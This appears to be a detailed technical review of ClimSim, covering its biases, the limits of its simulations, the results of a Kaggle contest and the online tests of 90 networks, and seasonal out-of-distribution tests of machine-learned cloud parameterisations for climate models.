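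Some errors remain in every version. The lower tropical atmosphere has too little water vapour and cloud, a bias that appears within the first few days and persists for years. The hybrid also produces too little rain just north of the equator and misses the rarest downpours. Other errors depend on the training run. One of the three constrained networks had a cloud error of 50 mg/kg in the summer months, while the other two stayed below 20 mg/kg.

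Most offline scores were about the same with and without the constraint, so they were little guide to how much it would help. The exception was liquid cloud above about 350 hPa, where the unconstrained U-Net had almost no skill and the constrained one was nearly perfect. In the training data, winds occasionally carry liquid cloud to those heights and the cloud-resolving model promptly removes it, so it has little effect on an average score. In a running climate model, cloud that the network fails to remove can build up for months. Hu and colleagues point out that a network trained on data from a correct simulation may not learn how to recover from incorrect states.

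This failure resembles the ones in warmer climates because both involve inputs outside the training range, but here the network produced those inputs itself. The remedy might also work in a warmer climate. Both rules depend on the condition of the air instead of a fixed height, so they should still work if warming pushes the clouds upward. Nobody seems to have tested this with Hu and colleagues' network. The constrained U-Net also uses relative humidity, as Beucler and colleagues recommended, but ClimSim has no second climate in which to measure the benefit.

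The first rule makes the network match a simplification in E3SM-MMF rather than real clouds, which can contain liquid water well below −20°C. Hu and colleagues note that the rule would not apply directly to a cloud-resolving model with more advanced cloud physics.

### What the simulation leaves out

Yu and colleagues acknowledge limits in the data. The most serious for studying warming is that sea temperatures repeat every year. The simulations include no climate change and no year-to-year variation in the sea, such as El Niño. The ocean also doesn't respond to the atmosphere. If it did, a hybrid model with too little cloud would let more sunlight into the sea, which would warm and change the weather above it. In ClimSim-Online the sea stays at its prescribed temperature, which probably keeps some errors smaller than they would be in a full climate model.

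ClimSim also leaves out some effects of aerosols, the fine particles that reflect sunlight and help clouds form. The main text of *ClimSim-Online* states that the simulations ignore aerosols' effect on radiation, and Hu and colleagues agree. An appendix to *ClimSim-Online* describes prescribed aerosols that do affect radiation, though this description may refer to E3SM-MMF in general. Either way, the cloud-resolving model doesn't calculate how aerosols change the number of droplets in a cloud, so a network can't learn this from the data.

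The cloud-resolving models are also simplified. Each is a two-dimensional slice with periodic sides, so air leaving one end comes back in at the other. A storm can move from one of the host model's columns to the next only through the averages that the host model carries. The slices also ignore hills and differences in the land surface within a column. Isolating the columns helps machine learning, because the correct outputs for a column never depend on its neighbours during a step. But a network trained on those outputs represents storms with the same simplifications.

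ClimSim's data don't include rain and snow still in the air at the end of a time step, so nobody can test exactly whether a network conserves water. Yu and colleagues estimate that this omission causes errors of a couple of per cent. They also left out the radiation that escapes from the top of the atmosphere, without which the energy budget can't be closed. In a simulation of several decades, small leaks of energy or water could be as large as the changes researchers want to measure.

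The online tests have so far used only the low-resolution grid. Hu and colleagues say this grid represents tropical rain, weather fronts and large storm systems poorly, so the network has to make up for part of the large-scale circulation as well as the clouds. They expect networks to need retraining for the finer grid, because its inputs have a different range. Changing the grid is therefore also a distribution shift, and a design that does well with 384 columns may not do well with 21,600. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025), which tests networks from a $50,000 competition on the same coarse grid, notes a smaller problem with the original dataset. It has no restart files, so online runs have to begin from a different atmosphere than the one that produced the training data.

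Finally, the reference data come from a model. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) compares rainfall in the high-resolution dataset with observations and finds that the dataset has too much, especially in the middle and high latitudes and in the tropical rain belt. A network that reproduced ClimSim perfectly would also produce too much rain.

### Whether a version with warmer climates exists

Yu and colleagues write that a multi-climate extension of ClimSim "should be developed", with simulations of future climates and more natural variability. No such extension seems to have appeared by December 2026.

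Computing time is probably not the reason ClimSim lacks a run with a warmer sea. The low-resolution model simulated about 11.5 years per day on eight graphics processors, so a ten-year run would take less than a day, or about 170 processor-hours. A high-resolution run would take about 9,500, which is most of the 9,800 that Yu and colleagues used for all three datasets. That is substantial, but far less than the roughly 960,000 they estimate for a standard 1,000-year control simulation. The low-resolution run alone would be enough to test any network trained on ClimSim at +4K, at least offline. It would leave out the direct effects of extra carbon dioxide, as most +4K experiments in this field do.

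Until someone publishes such a run, users can create a distribution shift only by splitting the existing data. Yu and colleagues suggest training a network on columns over cold surfaces and testing it on columns over warm ones. They advise caution in interpreting the results, because warm and cold columns in today's climate also come from different places. A column over the tropical Pacific differs from one over the North Atlantic in sunlight, winds and storm depth as well as surface temperature, and any of these differences could cause a network to fail on the warm columns.

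## The ClimSim competition: whether higher test scores gave better climate simulations

Anyone with a graphics processor can train a network on ClimSim and score it offline, without running a climate model. This let ClimSim's developers hold a public contest in 2024 for the best offline score. A follow-up study then trained 90 networks, using one design from each of the five winning teams and the earlier U-Net, and ran them all inside the host model. Most ran without trouble for years of simulated time, and a few were more accurate than any earlier network on at least one measure. But offline scores were a poor predictor of which networks would do well in the host model, and all six designs produced much the same errors.

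### A contest with a single score

The contest ran for three months on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. It accompanied the workshop *Machine Learning for Earth System Modeling* at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Teams had to predict what the cloud-resolving model would return for stored columns. About 700 teams competed for $50,000 and submitted more than 10,000 sets of predictions.

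The competition ranked teams by R² averaged over all outputs. This average gives every output the same weight, so the change in liquid cloud at a single level high in the atmosphere can count as much as the rain rate. Hundreds of teams beat the best score of Hu and colleagues' U-Net.

Many of the winning entries were weighted averages of several very different networks, whose errors partly cancel when averaged. The tenth-place team fitted a separate set of weights for each output because some of its networks were better at predicting cloud and others at predicting wind (Pandey 2024, in *AI for Climate Science*). The ninth-place team worked on making its networks faster, but training still took more than 24 hours on four graphics processors.

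### Six architectures, each trained in five ways

A weighted average of finely tuned networks can win a contest without showing which of its parts matter. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, which appeared in November 2025 with several contestants among its authors, therefore compares single networks under the same conditions. They differ in architecture, meaning the way a network arranges its calculations. The architectures combine three main building blocks, each of which handles the vertical column differently:

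- Convolution applies the same small calculation at every height and looks only at nearby levels.
- An LSTM (long short-term memory) goes through the column one level at a time and carries a running summary from each level to the next. The networks here do this both upwards and downwards.
- Attention calculates, for each level, how much weight to give to every other level. Air near the tropopause can then directly affect the prediction for air near the ground.

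The study tested six architectures:

| Architecture | Contest place of its team | How it handles the column |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Earlier baseline | Uses convolution to condense the column into fewer, thicker layers, then restores the detail |
| Squeezeformer | 1st | Alternates between convolution and attention; other researchers invented it for speech recognition |
| Pure ResLSTM | 2nd | Passes the column through ten LSTM blocks in a row |
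| Pao Model | 3rd | Processes the vertical profiles and the surface values separately, then combines them using convolution, attention and an LSTM |
| ConvNeXt | 4th | Uses only convolution, but looks at a wider range of levels at a time |
| Encoder-decoder LSTM | 5th | Makes a summary of the whole column, then gives it to an LSTM as extra input |

The team trained each architecture in five configurations:

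- **Standard.** The inputs are those that contestants had.
- **Confidence loss.** The network also estimates how large its own error will be, and training penalises bad estimates.
- **Difference loss.** Training also penalises errors in the contrast between neighbouring levels. If the true heating is 5 units at two levels, predictions of 6 and 6 have the same ordinary error as predictions of 6 and 4. Only the second pair gets the extra penalty, because it contains a contrast that doesn't exist.
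- **Three scalings.** The network receives each vertical profile in three versions. One scales every level separately, one scales the whole column together, and one uses a logarithm to bring extreme values closer to the rest.
- **Extra inputs.** The network also receives the large-scale tendencies, its own predictions from the two previous steps, and the latitude.

Training each combination with three seeds gave 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 networks. All were trained on the same 70 million columns, used relative humidity, and followed Hu and colleagues' rule for dividing cloud into liquid and ice.

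Training settings such as the learning rate were also the same for all 90, which put any architecture that needed a different learning rate at a disadvantage. The ranking might change if each architecture had its own best settings.

### Where the winners' lead came from

The winners scored far higher than the U-Net on the contest's leaderboard, but the gap nearly disappeared when *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* gave every architecture the same inputs, scaling and training, and tested single networks instead of averages of several. The Squeezeformer still had the best R² for every variable, while the Pao Model had the worst, although it came from the third-place team. The best offline scores were not consistently better than those Hu and colleagues had already published.

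Part of the original lead probably came from a rule that many contestants adopted for liquid cloud in the stratosphere. Instead of letting the network predict the tendency there, they calculated it:

liquid cloud tendency = −(liquid cloud at the start of the step) ÷ 1,200 s

A step lasts 1,200 seconds, so the rule removes all the liquid cloud in one step. For example, if a level contains 0.6 mg/kg of liquid cloud, the tendency is −0.0005 mg/kg per second.

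Hu and colleagues explain that the rule works because the cloud-resolving model tends to remove any liquid cloud that winds carry to levels too cold for liquid. The rule therefore almost always gives the correct answer at these levels.

The amounts are tiny, but they can still affect the score. Like desert rain, they hardly vary naturally, so even a minute error can make R² negative. The contest's U-Net had negative scores for liquid cloud in the stratosphere, possibly because of how it scaled its outputs. If a network scores −2 on 10 of 368 equally weighted outputs and the rule raises those scores to 1, its average rises by 10 × 3 ÷ 368, or about 0.08. To gain as much by predicting storms better, a team would have to raise its R² by an average of about 0.08 across all outputs.

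These scores are invented, and nobody has measured how much of the real gap the rule explains. The rule does address a real problem. Cloud that the network failed to remove spoiled Hu and colleagues' unconstrained simulations, and their own constraint affects liquid cloud at these levels in much the same way as the rule. But a team could use the rule to raise its score a lot without predicting heating, moistening or rain any better.

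### Which networks kept running

The team planned to run each network in the host model for five years. The table shows how many of the three runs in each combination crashed or developed very large errors, according to the descriptions in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*.

| Architecture | Standard | Confidence loss | Difference loss | Three scalings | Extra inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
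| Squeezeformer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Pure ResLSTM | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pao Model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Encoder-decoder LSTM | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column covers only four years because a programming mistake made 10 of those 18 runs use up the computer's memory during the fifth year.

Twenty-one of the 90 runs failed, and the failures had little to do with offline scores. Extra inputs raised the offline scores of all six architectures, but their online effect depended on the architecture. The Squeezeformer, which had the best offline scores, ran for five simulated years without the extra inputs but crashed within ten simulated days with them. ConvNeXt had very large temperature errors in the standard configuration, but with the extra inputs it had the lowest temperature error of any architecture. The U-Net ran stably with or without them.

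Similarly, the three scalings greatly improved the offline R² for liquid cloud above the 200 hPa level and for ice cloud above 400 hPa, where unrealistic clouds had caused trouble before. Yet 10 of the 18 runs with this configuration failed, more than with any other. Only the two architectures without convolution, the Pure ResLSTM and the encoder-decoder LSTM, ran without problems.

The researchers suggest that attention may be unsuitable for this task, because networks can easily use it to learn unphysical links between distant levels, and these links don't hold online. This fits earlier findings about networks that used humidity near the tropopause or temperatures in the stratosphere to predict what happens far below. But attention can't be the whole cause, since the Squeezeformer also uses it in the standard configuration, where nothing went wrong. Perhaps the extra inputs gave the Squeezeformer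 more misleading links to learn. They also include the network's own recent predictions, so an error in one step feeds directly into the next. Nobody has tested either explanation by removing the extra inputs one group at a time.

### When an offline score is useful

Offline scores still have some value. Sarauer and colleagues varied the amount of training data for their cloud network in the ICON model. Going from 200,000 to 20 million examples raised the offline R² from 0.67 to 0.74, and the hybrid ran for at least ten years instead of five days. They also tried a very small network, with 6,700 parameters, which scored 0.68 and lasted two months. Higher scores went with longer runs in these tests, but a difference of only 0.07 separated the network that lasted five days from the one that lasted at least ten years.

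*Navigating the Noise* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the study of 2,970 networks, also found that networks with lower offline errors tended to have lower online errors. Among the surviving networks of its standard design, the rank correlation between offline heating error and online temperature error was 0.86. These networks had randomly chosen settings, so some were much better than others offline. When Lin and colleagues changed the design, the two errors often did not change together. Removing dropout and training on absolute error each lowered the average offline heating error. But removing dropout lowered the typical online temperature error by about 1 K, while training on absolute error raised it by 1.2 K.

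So an offline score can help rule out badly trained networks of one design. It is much less useful for choosing between well-trained networks of different designs, which is the task in a contest with hundreds of strong entries. It also can't be used to pick the better seeds. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, networks that differed only in their seed had almost identical offline scores, but in several combinations one failed online and another did not.

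### How much accuracy improved

The study compares its best runs with the best results that Hu and colleagues had achieved over five years. These are the largest reductions in RMSE:

| Quantity | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 11.1% |
| Water vapour | 8% |
| Liquid cloud | 20.2% |
| Ice cloud | 17.6% |
| East–west wind | 12.9% |
| North–south wind | 20.3% |

The reductions come from different runs, and no single run beat the earlier results on everything. For water vapour, only one of the 90 networks beat the earlier result, a U-Net trained with the confidence loss. The U-Net architecture did not come from the contest, but the confidence loss came from the winning team. For liquid cloud, seven runs beat the earlier result, and five of them used the encoder-decoder LSTM.

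Some of these gains may be due to luck. The best of dozens of runs will usually look better than the best of a few, even if the designs are equally good. Hu and colleagues' two five-year runs used the same architecture and inputs, with somewhat different training settings, and their temperature errors were 0.99 K and 1.21 K. That 18% difference is larger than the 11.1% improvement since. The reductions for cloud and north–south wind are larger, but it is hard to say whether they reflect better designs without knowing how much those errors vary between seeds.

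The memory problem also distorts the five-year comparison, which includes only runs that completed all five years. Because of crashes and memory failures, only three of the 18 runs with extra inputs seem to have done so. ConvNeXt's good results with extra inputs come from the four-year comparison, so its best runs may be missing from the five-year one.

The architectures also differed in speed. ConvNeXt was the fastest online, even though it has the second-largest number of parameters. The encoder-decoder LSTM and the Pao Model came next, and the U-Net and the Pure ResLSTM were slower. The researchers recommend the encoder-decoder LSTM as a baseline for future work because it is fast and has low errors, though not with every seed. They also warn that nobody had optimised the code, so the speed ranking could change.

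### The errors that all the designs share

The differences between architectures may matter less than their similarities. Nearly all the simulations in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* have a similar pattern of errors in average temperature and humidity across latitudes and heights. For example, the air high above the poles is too warm, as several earlier studies with other networks and host models had also found.

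Every architecture in every configuration produces too little water vapour, especially in the tropics, and the vapour varies too little. In the standard configuration, all six also underestimate the heaviest rain. Extra inputs partly correct this. The improvement may come from the network's recent predictions, which could contain information about how clouds are arranged inside the column that the averages leave out, or from the large-scale tendencies.

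The networks also make the same errors offline, without feedback from the host model. In the tropics, they add too much moisture near the surface and too little higher up, and the error grows with the amount of rain. The error has the same direction for every seed, architecture and configuration. The researchers conclude that a more sophisticated architecture is unlikely to fix it, at least if the network still returns a single prediction for each column.

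The contest's score gave teams little reason to fix such errors. In the earlier example, a network typically misses the heating by 0.04 K per step and has a constant bias of 0.001 K. The bias contributes (0.001 ÷ 0.04)², or 1 part in 1,600, to the mean squared error. Removing it completely would raise an R² of 0.6 to 0.60025. Contestants would not notice that change in score, but the bias can add up when the network runs online.

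The cause could be something the 90 networks share besides their data, such as the Huber loss, the measure of error they all minimised in training. This loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. Lin and colleagues note that training on squared errors teaches a network to predict the average outcome for a given input, whereas training on absolute errors teaches it to predict the median. The Huber loss lies between the two. This hardly matters for most quantities, but the average and median can be far apart for storms. If the same column produces no rain nine times out of ten and 50 mm per day the tenth time, the average is 5 mm per day and the median is zero. A network that leans towards the median would produce too little rain on average, and would also get the accompanying drying and heating wrong.

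This could explain part of the bias in rainy places, but it is untested. It can't explain everything, because most of Lin and colleagues' 2,970 networks were trained on squared errors, and their best simulations were still too warm at the poles.

All 90 networks also use the cloud constraint, and they have similar offline biases in liquid and ice cloud. The original predictions from the first- and second-place teams, which did not use the constraint, lack these biases. The researchers consider the constraint a plausible cause, though they haven't tested this by removing it. If they are right, the constraint makes the predicted clouds slightly worse at each step, even though it keeps the simulations stable.

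Two proposed changes are to add a penalty for average bias to the training loss and to give the networks more information about the clouds inside each column. Both can be tried with any of the six architectures.

### What three seeds can settle

*Crowdsourcing the Frontier* presents its comparisons between architectures as observations to follow up, not firm findings, because each combination has only three seeds. This caution is sensible for most of the comparisons. If a design's networks fail a third of the time, three runs will still all succeed about 30% of the time, so zero failures in the table is only weak evidence that a design is reliable.

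The largest effects, the Squeezeformer's crashes with extra inputs and ConvNeXt's failures in the standard configuration, are very unlikely to be caused by chance differences between seeds. In five combinations, all three runs failed. If the 21 failures had been spread at random among the 90 runs, there would probably be no such combination. The failures may still depend on the training settings, which were the same for every seed.

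Small differences in accuracy would take many more runs to establish. The 90 networks took about 8,300 processor-hours to train and run, or roughly 92 each. The total would be about 80,000 hours with 29 seeds for each of the 30 combinations, Lin and colleagues' lowest estimate, and more than a million with 384, their highest. Picking two or three promising combinations and training many seeds of each would take much less computing time.

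### Whether the contest succeeded

*Crowdsourcing the Frontier* argues that it did, mainly because stable simulations are now reproducible. Before this study, Hu and colleagues' U-Net was the only network that had run for years in a multi-scale model with continents while predicting all of the cloud-resolving model's outputs, including cloud. Now five of six architectures, all but ConvNeXt, have done so for five years in the standard configuration with every seed, 15 runs in total. The paper calls this an important milestone, and its case is strong. The standard configuration has no memory, and in the larger study only 10% of the networks without memory completed even one year.

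It is less clear that the contest made the networks stable. Five very different architectures are all stable, probably because of something they share, and most of what they share comes from Hu and colleagues, including the cloud constraint, the scaling of the outputs and the practice of setting some tendencies to zero near the top of the model. The new study did not run any network without the cloud constraint. It also left out plain feed-forward networks. Hu and colleagues had run those only without the constraint, and all of them crashed, so nobody knows whether a plain network would be stable with it.

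The group that compared ClimSim's rainfall with observations also adopted three ideas from the contest, the encoder-decoder LSTM, the confidence loss and the difference loss, and ran a network for 20 simulated years in ICON, a different climate model. The contest was also arguably the largest search yet for network designs for this kind of problem. Decision trees often win contests with tabular data, but the winning entries in this one consisted mainly of neural networks, which is some evidence that the problem needs complex networks.

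The contest did not show that a higher offline score leads to a better climate simulation, and the researchers say this limits how much progress to expect from contests with a single offline score. A contest could instead run the best entries in the host model before awarding prizes. Each online run in this study took about 43 processor-hours, so testing 50 finalists with three seeds each would take around 6,400 processor-hours, less than the study used in total.

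The study also does not show whether any of these hybrids is better than a conventional climate model. The researchers compared them only with the multi-scale model, not with observations or with versions of E3SM that use ordinary formulas. They reasoned that the ordinary versions are different models, not tuned to match the multi-scale one. That is a fair reason when the aim is to copy the multi-scale model, but someone choosing a model would want the comparison.

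Finally, all 90 networks ran only in the climate they were trained on, and a design that is stable there may not be stable in a warmer one. The extra inputs that made ConvNeXt so accurate include latitude, which helps predict the weather in a column when the climate is fixed. With 4 degrees of warming, each column's latitude stays the same but its air changes, so a network that relies on latitude could go wrong. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also criticize ClimSim's evaluation in general for testing networks only in their training climate, and have tested these architectures on seasons missing from the training data.

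## ClimSim models tested on seasons they were not trained on

ClimSim has no data from a warmer climate, but it does cover different seasons, which Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used in May 2026 for an out-of-distribution test that needs no new simulation. They trained networks on one season and tested them on the other three, and errors tended to grow with the difference between the training and test seasons. They also argue that performance on an unseen season indicates how a network would perform in a changed climate, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

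### The error ratio and the energy distance

Suppose that a network trained on winter columns has an average error of 1.0 on winter and 3.0 on summer. Its error has tripled, but summer may simply be harder to predict, for example because it has more thunderstorms. If a network of the same design trained on summer has an error of 2.0 on the same summer columns, the error ratio is

3.0 ÷ 2.0 = 1.5

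Summer being harder then accounts for a factor of 2 in the tripling, and training the network on the wrong season accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues calculate the ratio from mean absolute errors and average its logarithm, so a doubling and a halving cancel out.

They measure how different two seasons are with the energy distance. If D(A, B) is the average distance between a random column from season A and a random column from season B, then

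energy distance = 2 × D(A, B) − D(A, A) − D(B, B)

The energy distance is zero only if the two seasons have identical distributions. For a single input, the distance between two columns is the difference between their values. Suppose winter has temperatures of 0 and 2°C and spring has 4 and 6°C, all equally likely. The four winter–spring pairs are 4, 6, 2 and 4 degrees apart, so D(A, B), their average, is 4. Two random draws from the same season differ by 0 or 2 degrees, which averages 1, so the energy distance is 2 × 4 − 1 − 1 = 6. A summer with 10 and 12°C would have an energy distance of 18 from winter.

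If winter instead had temperatures of 0 and 10°C and spring had 4 and 14°C, spring would still be 4 degrees warmer on average, but the energy distance would be only 4. The same shift gives a smaller distance when the weather varies more, which is reasonable because varied training data already cover more of the new season. For real columns, the distance combines all the inputs after scaling them to similar ranges.

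### 336 networks, each trained on one season

The study covers four regions, the tropics and the middle latitudes (30–60°) of each hemisphere. Within each region, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues divided the columns into four seasons of three months. They used seven architectures: the five from the ClimSim contest, Hu and colleagues' U-Net, and a plain network with one hidden layer of 128 units. With three seeds for each combination, the totals are

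7 architectures × 4 regions × 4 seasons × 3 seeds = 336 networks

336 networks × 3 unseen seasons = 1,008 tests

Splitting ClimSim by season within a fixed region avoids part of the problem with splitting it by surface temperature, because the training and test columns come from the same places.

Each network has 1,399 inputs, including the large-scale tendencies, the cloud-resolving model's tendencies from the two previous steps, and the latitude. The humidity input is already relative humidity, the most effective of Beucler and colleagues' three changes. The 308 outputs are eight surface quantities and five tendencies at each of 60 levels. One of the five is the change in total cloud, which replaces separate changes in liquid and ice. All the architectures share the same training settings, so the results may not show any of them at its best.

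### A drift in ClimSim's upper levels

The error ratio needs a fair baseline. Even a network trained on summer is tested under some distribution shift if summers late in the simulation differ from earlier ones. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that the distribution of columns in the raw ClimSim data changes from year to year, mainly in the upper atmosphere, and that years further apart differ more.

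They attribute this to the start of the simulation. ClimSim's developers discarded one month to let the model settle, but the stratosphere changes too slowly to settle in that time. The usual split makes the drift matter more because it puts the early years in training and the late ones in the test. For example, *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* trained on the first seven years and one month, and tested on most of the last two years. ClimSim's standard test data are therefore not perfectly in-distribution at these levels, although the sea temperatures repeat exactly.

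Stanley-Clamp and colleagues removed the drift by setting the top 15 of the 60 levels to zero, as earlier ClimSim studies had done. The cloud-resolving model does not use the top 10 levels, and the next five lie in its sponge layer, where the model damps motion artificially. Without these levels, the distribution stayed steady over the whole dataset.

They describe the removed levels as noise, which is not quite right for heating. According to Hu and colleagues, the cloud-resolving model stops at level 50 because it relies on an approximation that fails in very thin air, but the radiation calculation covers all 60 levels. The heating at the removed levels is therefore real, and the seasonal test does not cover it.

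### Errors grow with the difference between seasons

The table shows the correlation between energy distance and the logarithm of the error ratio for each architecture. A value of 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Architecture | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder LSTM | 0.54 |
| Squeezeformer | 0.53 |
| Plain network | 0.48 |
| Pao Model | 0.48 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.47 |
| Pure ResLSTM | 0.37 |
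| U-Net | 0.34 |

The correlation is also positive in every region (0.45 to 0.57) and for every training season (0.21 to 0.48). Among groups of outputs, it is 0.54 for rain, snow and wind, 0.51 for radiation, and 0.32 for heating, moistening and cloud. Warming tests have mostly concentrated on heating and moistening, so the correlation is weakest in the group most relevant for comparison with them.

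The correlations in the table measure how consistently the error grows with the shift, not how fast, so they don't rank the architectures by robustness. An architecture whose errors rose steeply but erratically could have a lower correlation than one whose errors rose slightly but steadily. The correlations are also moderate. At a correlation of 0.34, a straight line through the points explains 12% of the variation in the logarithm of the ratio, and at 0.54 it explains 29%.

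Almost all the correlations are statistically significant, but the tests probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. Energy distance is the same in both directions, so four seasons give only six distances per region, or 24 in all. Hundreds of points share these 24 values, and points from the same pair of seasons are far from independent. The agreement between regions is probably better evidence than the significance levels, because each region has its own weather and its own six distances.

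The published correlations are also missing 102 points, with no explanation. They use 906 points, which appear to be averages over the three seeds, split into three groups of outputs. A full set would have 7 × 4 × 12 × 3 = 1,008 points (coincidentally also the number of tests). All the missing points are from the southern middle latitudes. The counts for each architecture imply that the Squeezeformer and the Pao Model have no results there, and that the Pure ResLSTM has only six of its 36. The general result still holds, since the Squeezeformer and the Pao Model both show it clearly in the other three regions, but the missing points make comparisons between architectures even less reliable.

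### Where the pattern breaks

Some networks predicted an unseen season better than networks trained on that season did, which gives an error ratio below 1. This happened mainly for changes in lower-atmosphere cloud. Networks trained on September to November predicted June to August better than networks trained on June to August did. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues explain that cloud changes vary more in September to November and cover nearly the full range found in June to August. Similarly, O'Gorman and Dwyer's random forest learned more from a warm climate than from a cool one because the warm climate contained both warm and cool columns.

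The exception also shows a weakness of the error ratio. The ratio divides by the error of a network trained on the test season, which may not be the lowest error that the design can reach. If that network is poor, a ratio close to 1 is little evidence that the network trained on other seasons is good.

Another exception concerns radiation. Networks trained on December to February predicted March to May better than September to November, although March to May is further away by energy distance. The main reason was infrared radiation reaching the surface, which depends on the temperature and humidity of the air. In the northern middle latitudes, spring air is still cold and dry, while autumn air keeps some of the summer's warmth. Networks trained on June to August also did better on March to May, but because of sunlight, which is strong in late spring and weakens through the autumn.

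The energy distance doesn't reflect this because it combines all the inputs, most of which have little to do with any particular output. A distance calculated from temperature at 850 hPa alone ranks the seasons correctly for infrared radiation. But using such a measure requires knowing which inputs matter for each output, which is much the same knowledge needed to rewrite the inputs by hand.

### Whether seasons predict a change of climate

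Seasonal tests would be useful if they predicted performance under warming, because they can be run on any dataset that covers a full year. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also consider them more realistic than tests that warm the ocean by the same amount everywhere. To support the link between seasonal tests and performance under warming, they used ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a record of past weather that combines observations with a weather model.

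They first showed that the climate has shifted. For every month from 1979 to 2025, they calculated global averages of temperature, rainfall, water vapour and the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, which rises as the air below it warms. They then compared 1979–1988 with each later period. To test whether chance could explain a difference, they pooled the months from both periods, divided them at random 1,000 times, and counted how often the random halves differed as much as the real periods did. The later the period, the less likely chance was to explain the difference.

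This test wrongly assumes that the months are exchangeable. A strong El Niño can warm the globe for most of a year, so a dozen warm months in a row may amount to a single event. Random shuffling scatters them across both halves, which makes the test overstate significance. The yearly cycle has the opposite effect. Each real decade has ten Januaries and ten Julys, but a random half may have more of one than the other, so random halves differ more than they should. Shuffling whole years would correct both problems.

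The conclusion does not depend on this test, since other evidence already shows that the Earth has warmed since the 1980s. However, even a small shift is easy to detect in global averages, because averaging removes most of the weather. A learned parameterisation receives single columns, whose temperature can change more in a day than the global average has in forty years. The test is therefore little guide to how difficult the shift is for a network.

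The more important experiment asked whether networks that do well on an unseen season also do well on a later climate. It used 200 plain networks with randomly chosen settings, such as 2 to 6 hidden layers. Each had to predict the rainfall in one grid cell in one month from three numbers: the temperature near the surface, the height of the 500 hPa level and the total water vapour in the column. In each region, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained every design in two ways:

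- on one season from all years, with the opposite season as the test
- on all months of 1979–1988, with 2019–2025 as the test

They excluded designs that failed to fit the training data. Among the rest, designs with lower errors on the unseen season also tended to have lower errors in 2019–2025. This relationship was statistically significant in three of the four regions.

These correlations are evidence, but they have a simpler explanation. Some of the 200 designs are presumably better than others at predicting rain under any conditions, so they would have lower errors in both tests even if seasonal change had nothing in common with climate change. The correlations cannot rule this out because they use raw errors, not the error ratios that the same paper recommends for ClimSim. A better check would be to test whether the seasonal error predicts the error in 2019–2025 more accurately than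 an ordinary validation error does.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues say that one region showed no significant relationship because climate change there was too weak to separate good designs from bad ones. They add that one can recognise such cases in advance from how much the designs differ in the accuracy they lose under climate change. But calculating that loss requires data from the changed climate, which exist for the years up to 2025 but not for 2060.

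The paper is also inconsistent about which season the networks were trained on. The main text describes training on the cooler season and testing on the warmer one, but a table in the appendix gives the reverse for three of the four regions. The captions of two graphs also contradict the text that introduces them. The order matters because earlier experiments found that generalizing to a warmer climate was much harder than generalizing to a cooler one.

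Even without these problems, the experiment would differ greatly from testing a learned parameterisation at +4K. The Earth warmed by a little under 1 degree between the two periods, and predicting monthly rain from three numbers is far simpler than predicting 308 outputs every 20 minutes. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single process at a single time step, and that it is unclear how far the finding generalises.

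### The argument from emergent constraints

Their other defence comes from emergent constraints in climate science, which are relationships, found by comparing many climate models, between something measurable today and something uncertain about the future. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) reviews the method, and its main example uses seasons. Melting snow exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and causes further warming. The strength of this feedback in a warmer future varies almost threefold between climate models. But models in which it is strong each spring also have a strong feedback under climate change, and this has held for three generations of models. Satellites can measure the spring feedback, and the measurement indicates which models' projections of the feedback to trust.

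Williamson and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why seasons can be informative. For a simple linear system that takes a time τ to adjust to a disturbance,

long-term sensitivity = (seasonal response ÷ seasonal disturbance) × √(1 + (2πτ)²)

with τ in years. If the system adjusts in 10 days, the square root is about 1.015, so the seasonal response is within 2% of the long-term one. For a system that takes 10 years, such as a slowly growing store of carbon, the factor is about 63, and the seasons reveal very little unless someone knows τ accurately. Clouds and storms adjust within days at most, so they are on the favourable side of this calculation. This supports Stanley-Clamp and colleagues' view that the same physics connects inputs to outputs in every season and in a warmer climate.

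However, a trained network is not a simple linear system, and its behaviour outside its training range depends on its design as well as on the physics. Emergent constraints also concern how strongly a simulated climate responds, whereas the seasonal test measures prediction error. The closest equivalent to an emergent constraint would be to give many ClimSim networks both a seasonal test and a +4K test and check whether the results agree. Nobody seems to have done this, and ClimSim has no +4K data.

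Emergent constraints also have a mixed record, especially for clouds. Williamson and colleagues report that several constraints on climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) had less predictive power in the next generation of models. Most of those constraints involve clouds, and the newer models had new cloud formulas.

One study that Stanley-Clamp and colleagues cite in support, *The seasonal cycle in coupled ocean atmosphere general circulation models* (Covey, Abe-Ouchi and colleagues, 2000), found only a small positive correlation between the seasonal cycle of temperature and climate sensitivity among 17 models. Covey and colleagues concluded that a realistic seasonal cycle is necessary for confidence in a model's projections, but not sufficient unless similar processes control both. The study is therefore weaker support than Stanley-Clamp and colleagues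 suggest when they describe it as using the seasonal cycle to constrain climate sensitivity.

Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, make a similar point from a machine learning perspective. They argue that measurements of the present are always linked indirectly to future responses, and that a model that matches the present better won't necessarily give a better projection. They still think that relating projections to observable quantities "has no real substitute", but want researchers to test each proposed relationship on data that weren't used to find it. By that standard, the seasonal test is promising but still needs to be checked against simulations of a warmer climate.

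### How a season differs from a warmer climate

A network meant for a real climate model would train on all four seasons, so its training data would include every kind of column in the seasonal test. The test therefore evaluates network designs rather than finished networks. Each network in the test also trained on less than 5% of ClimSim, because it used only one season of data from the band between 30° and 60° in one hemisphere, which covers about 18% of the globe.

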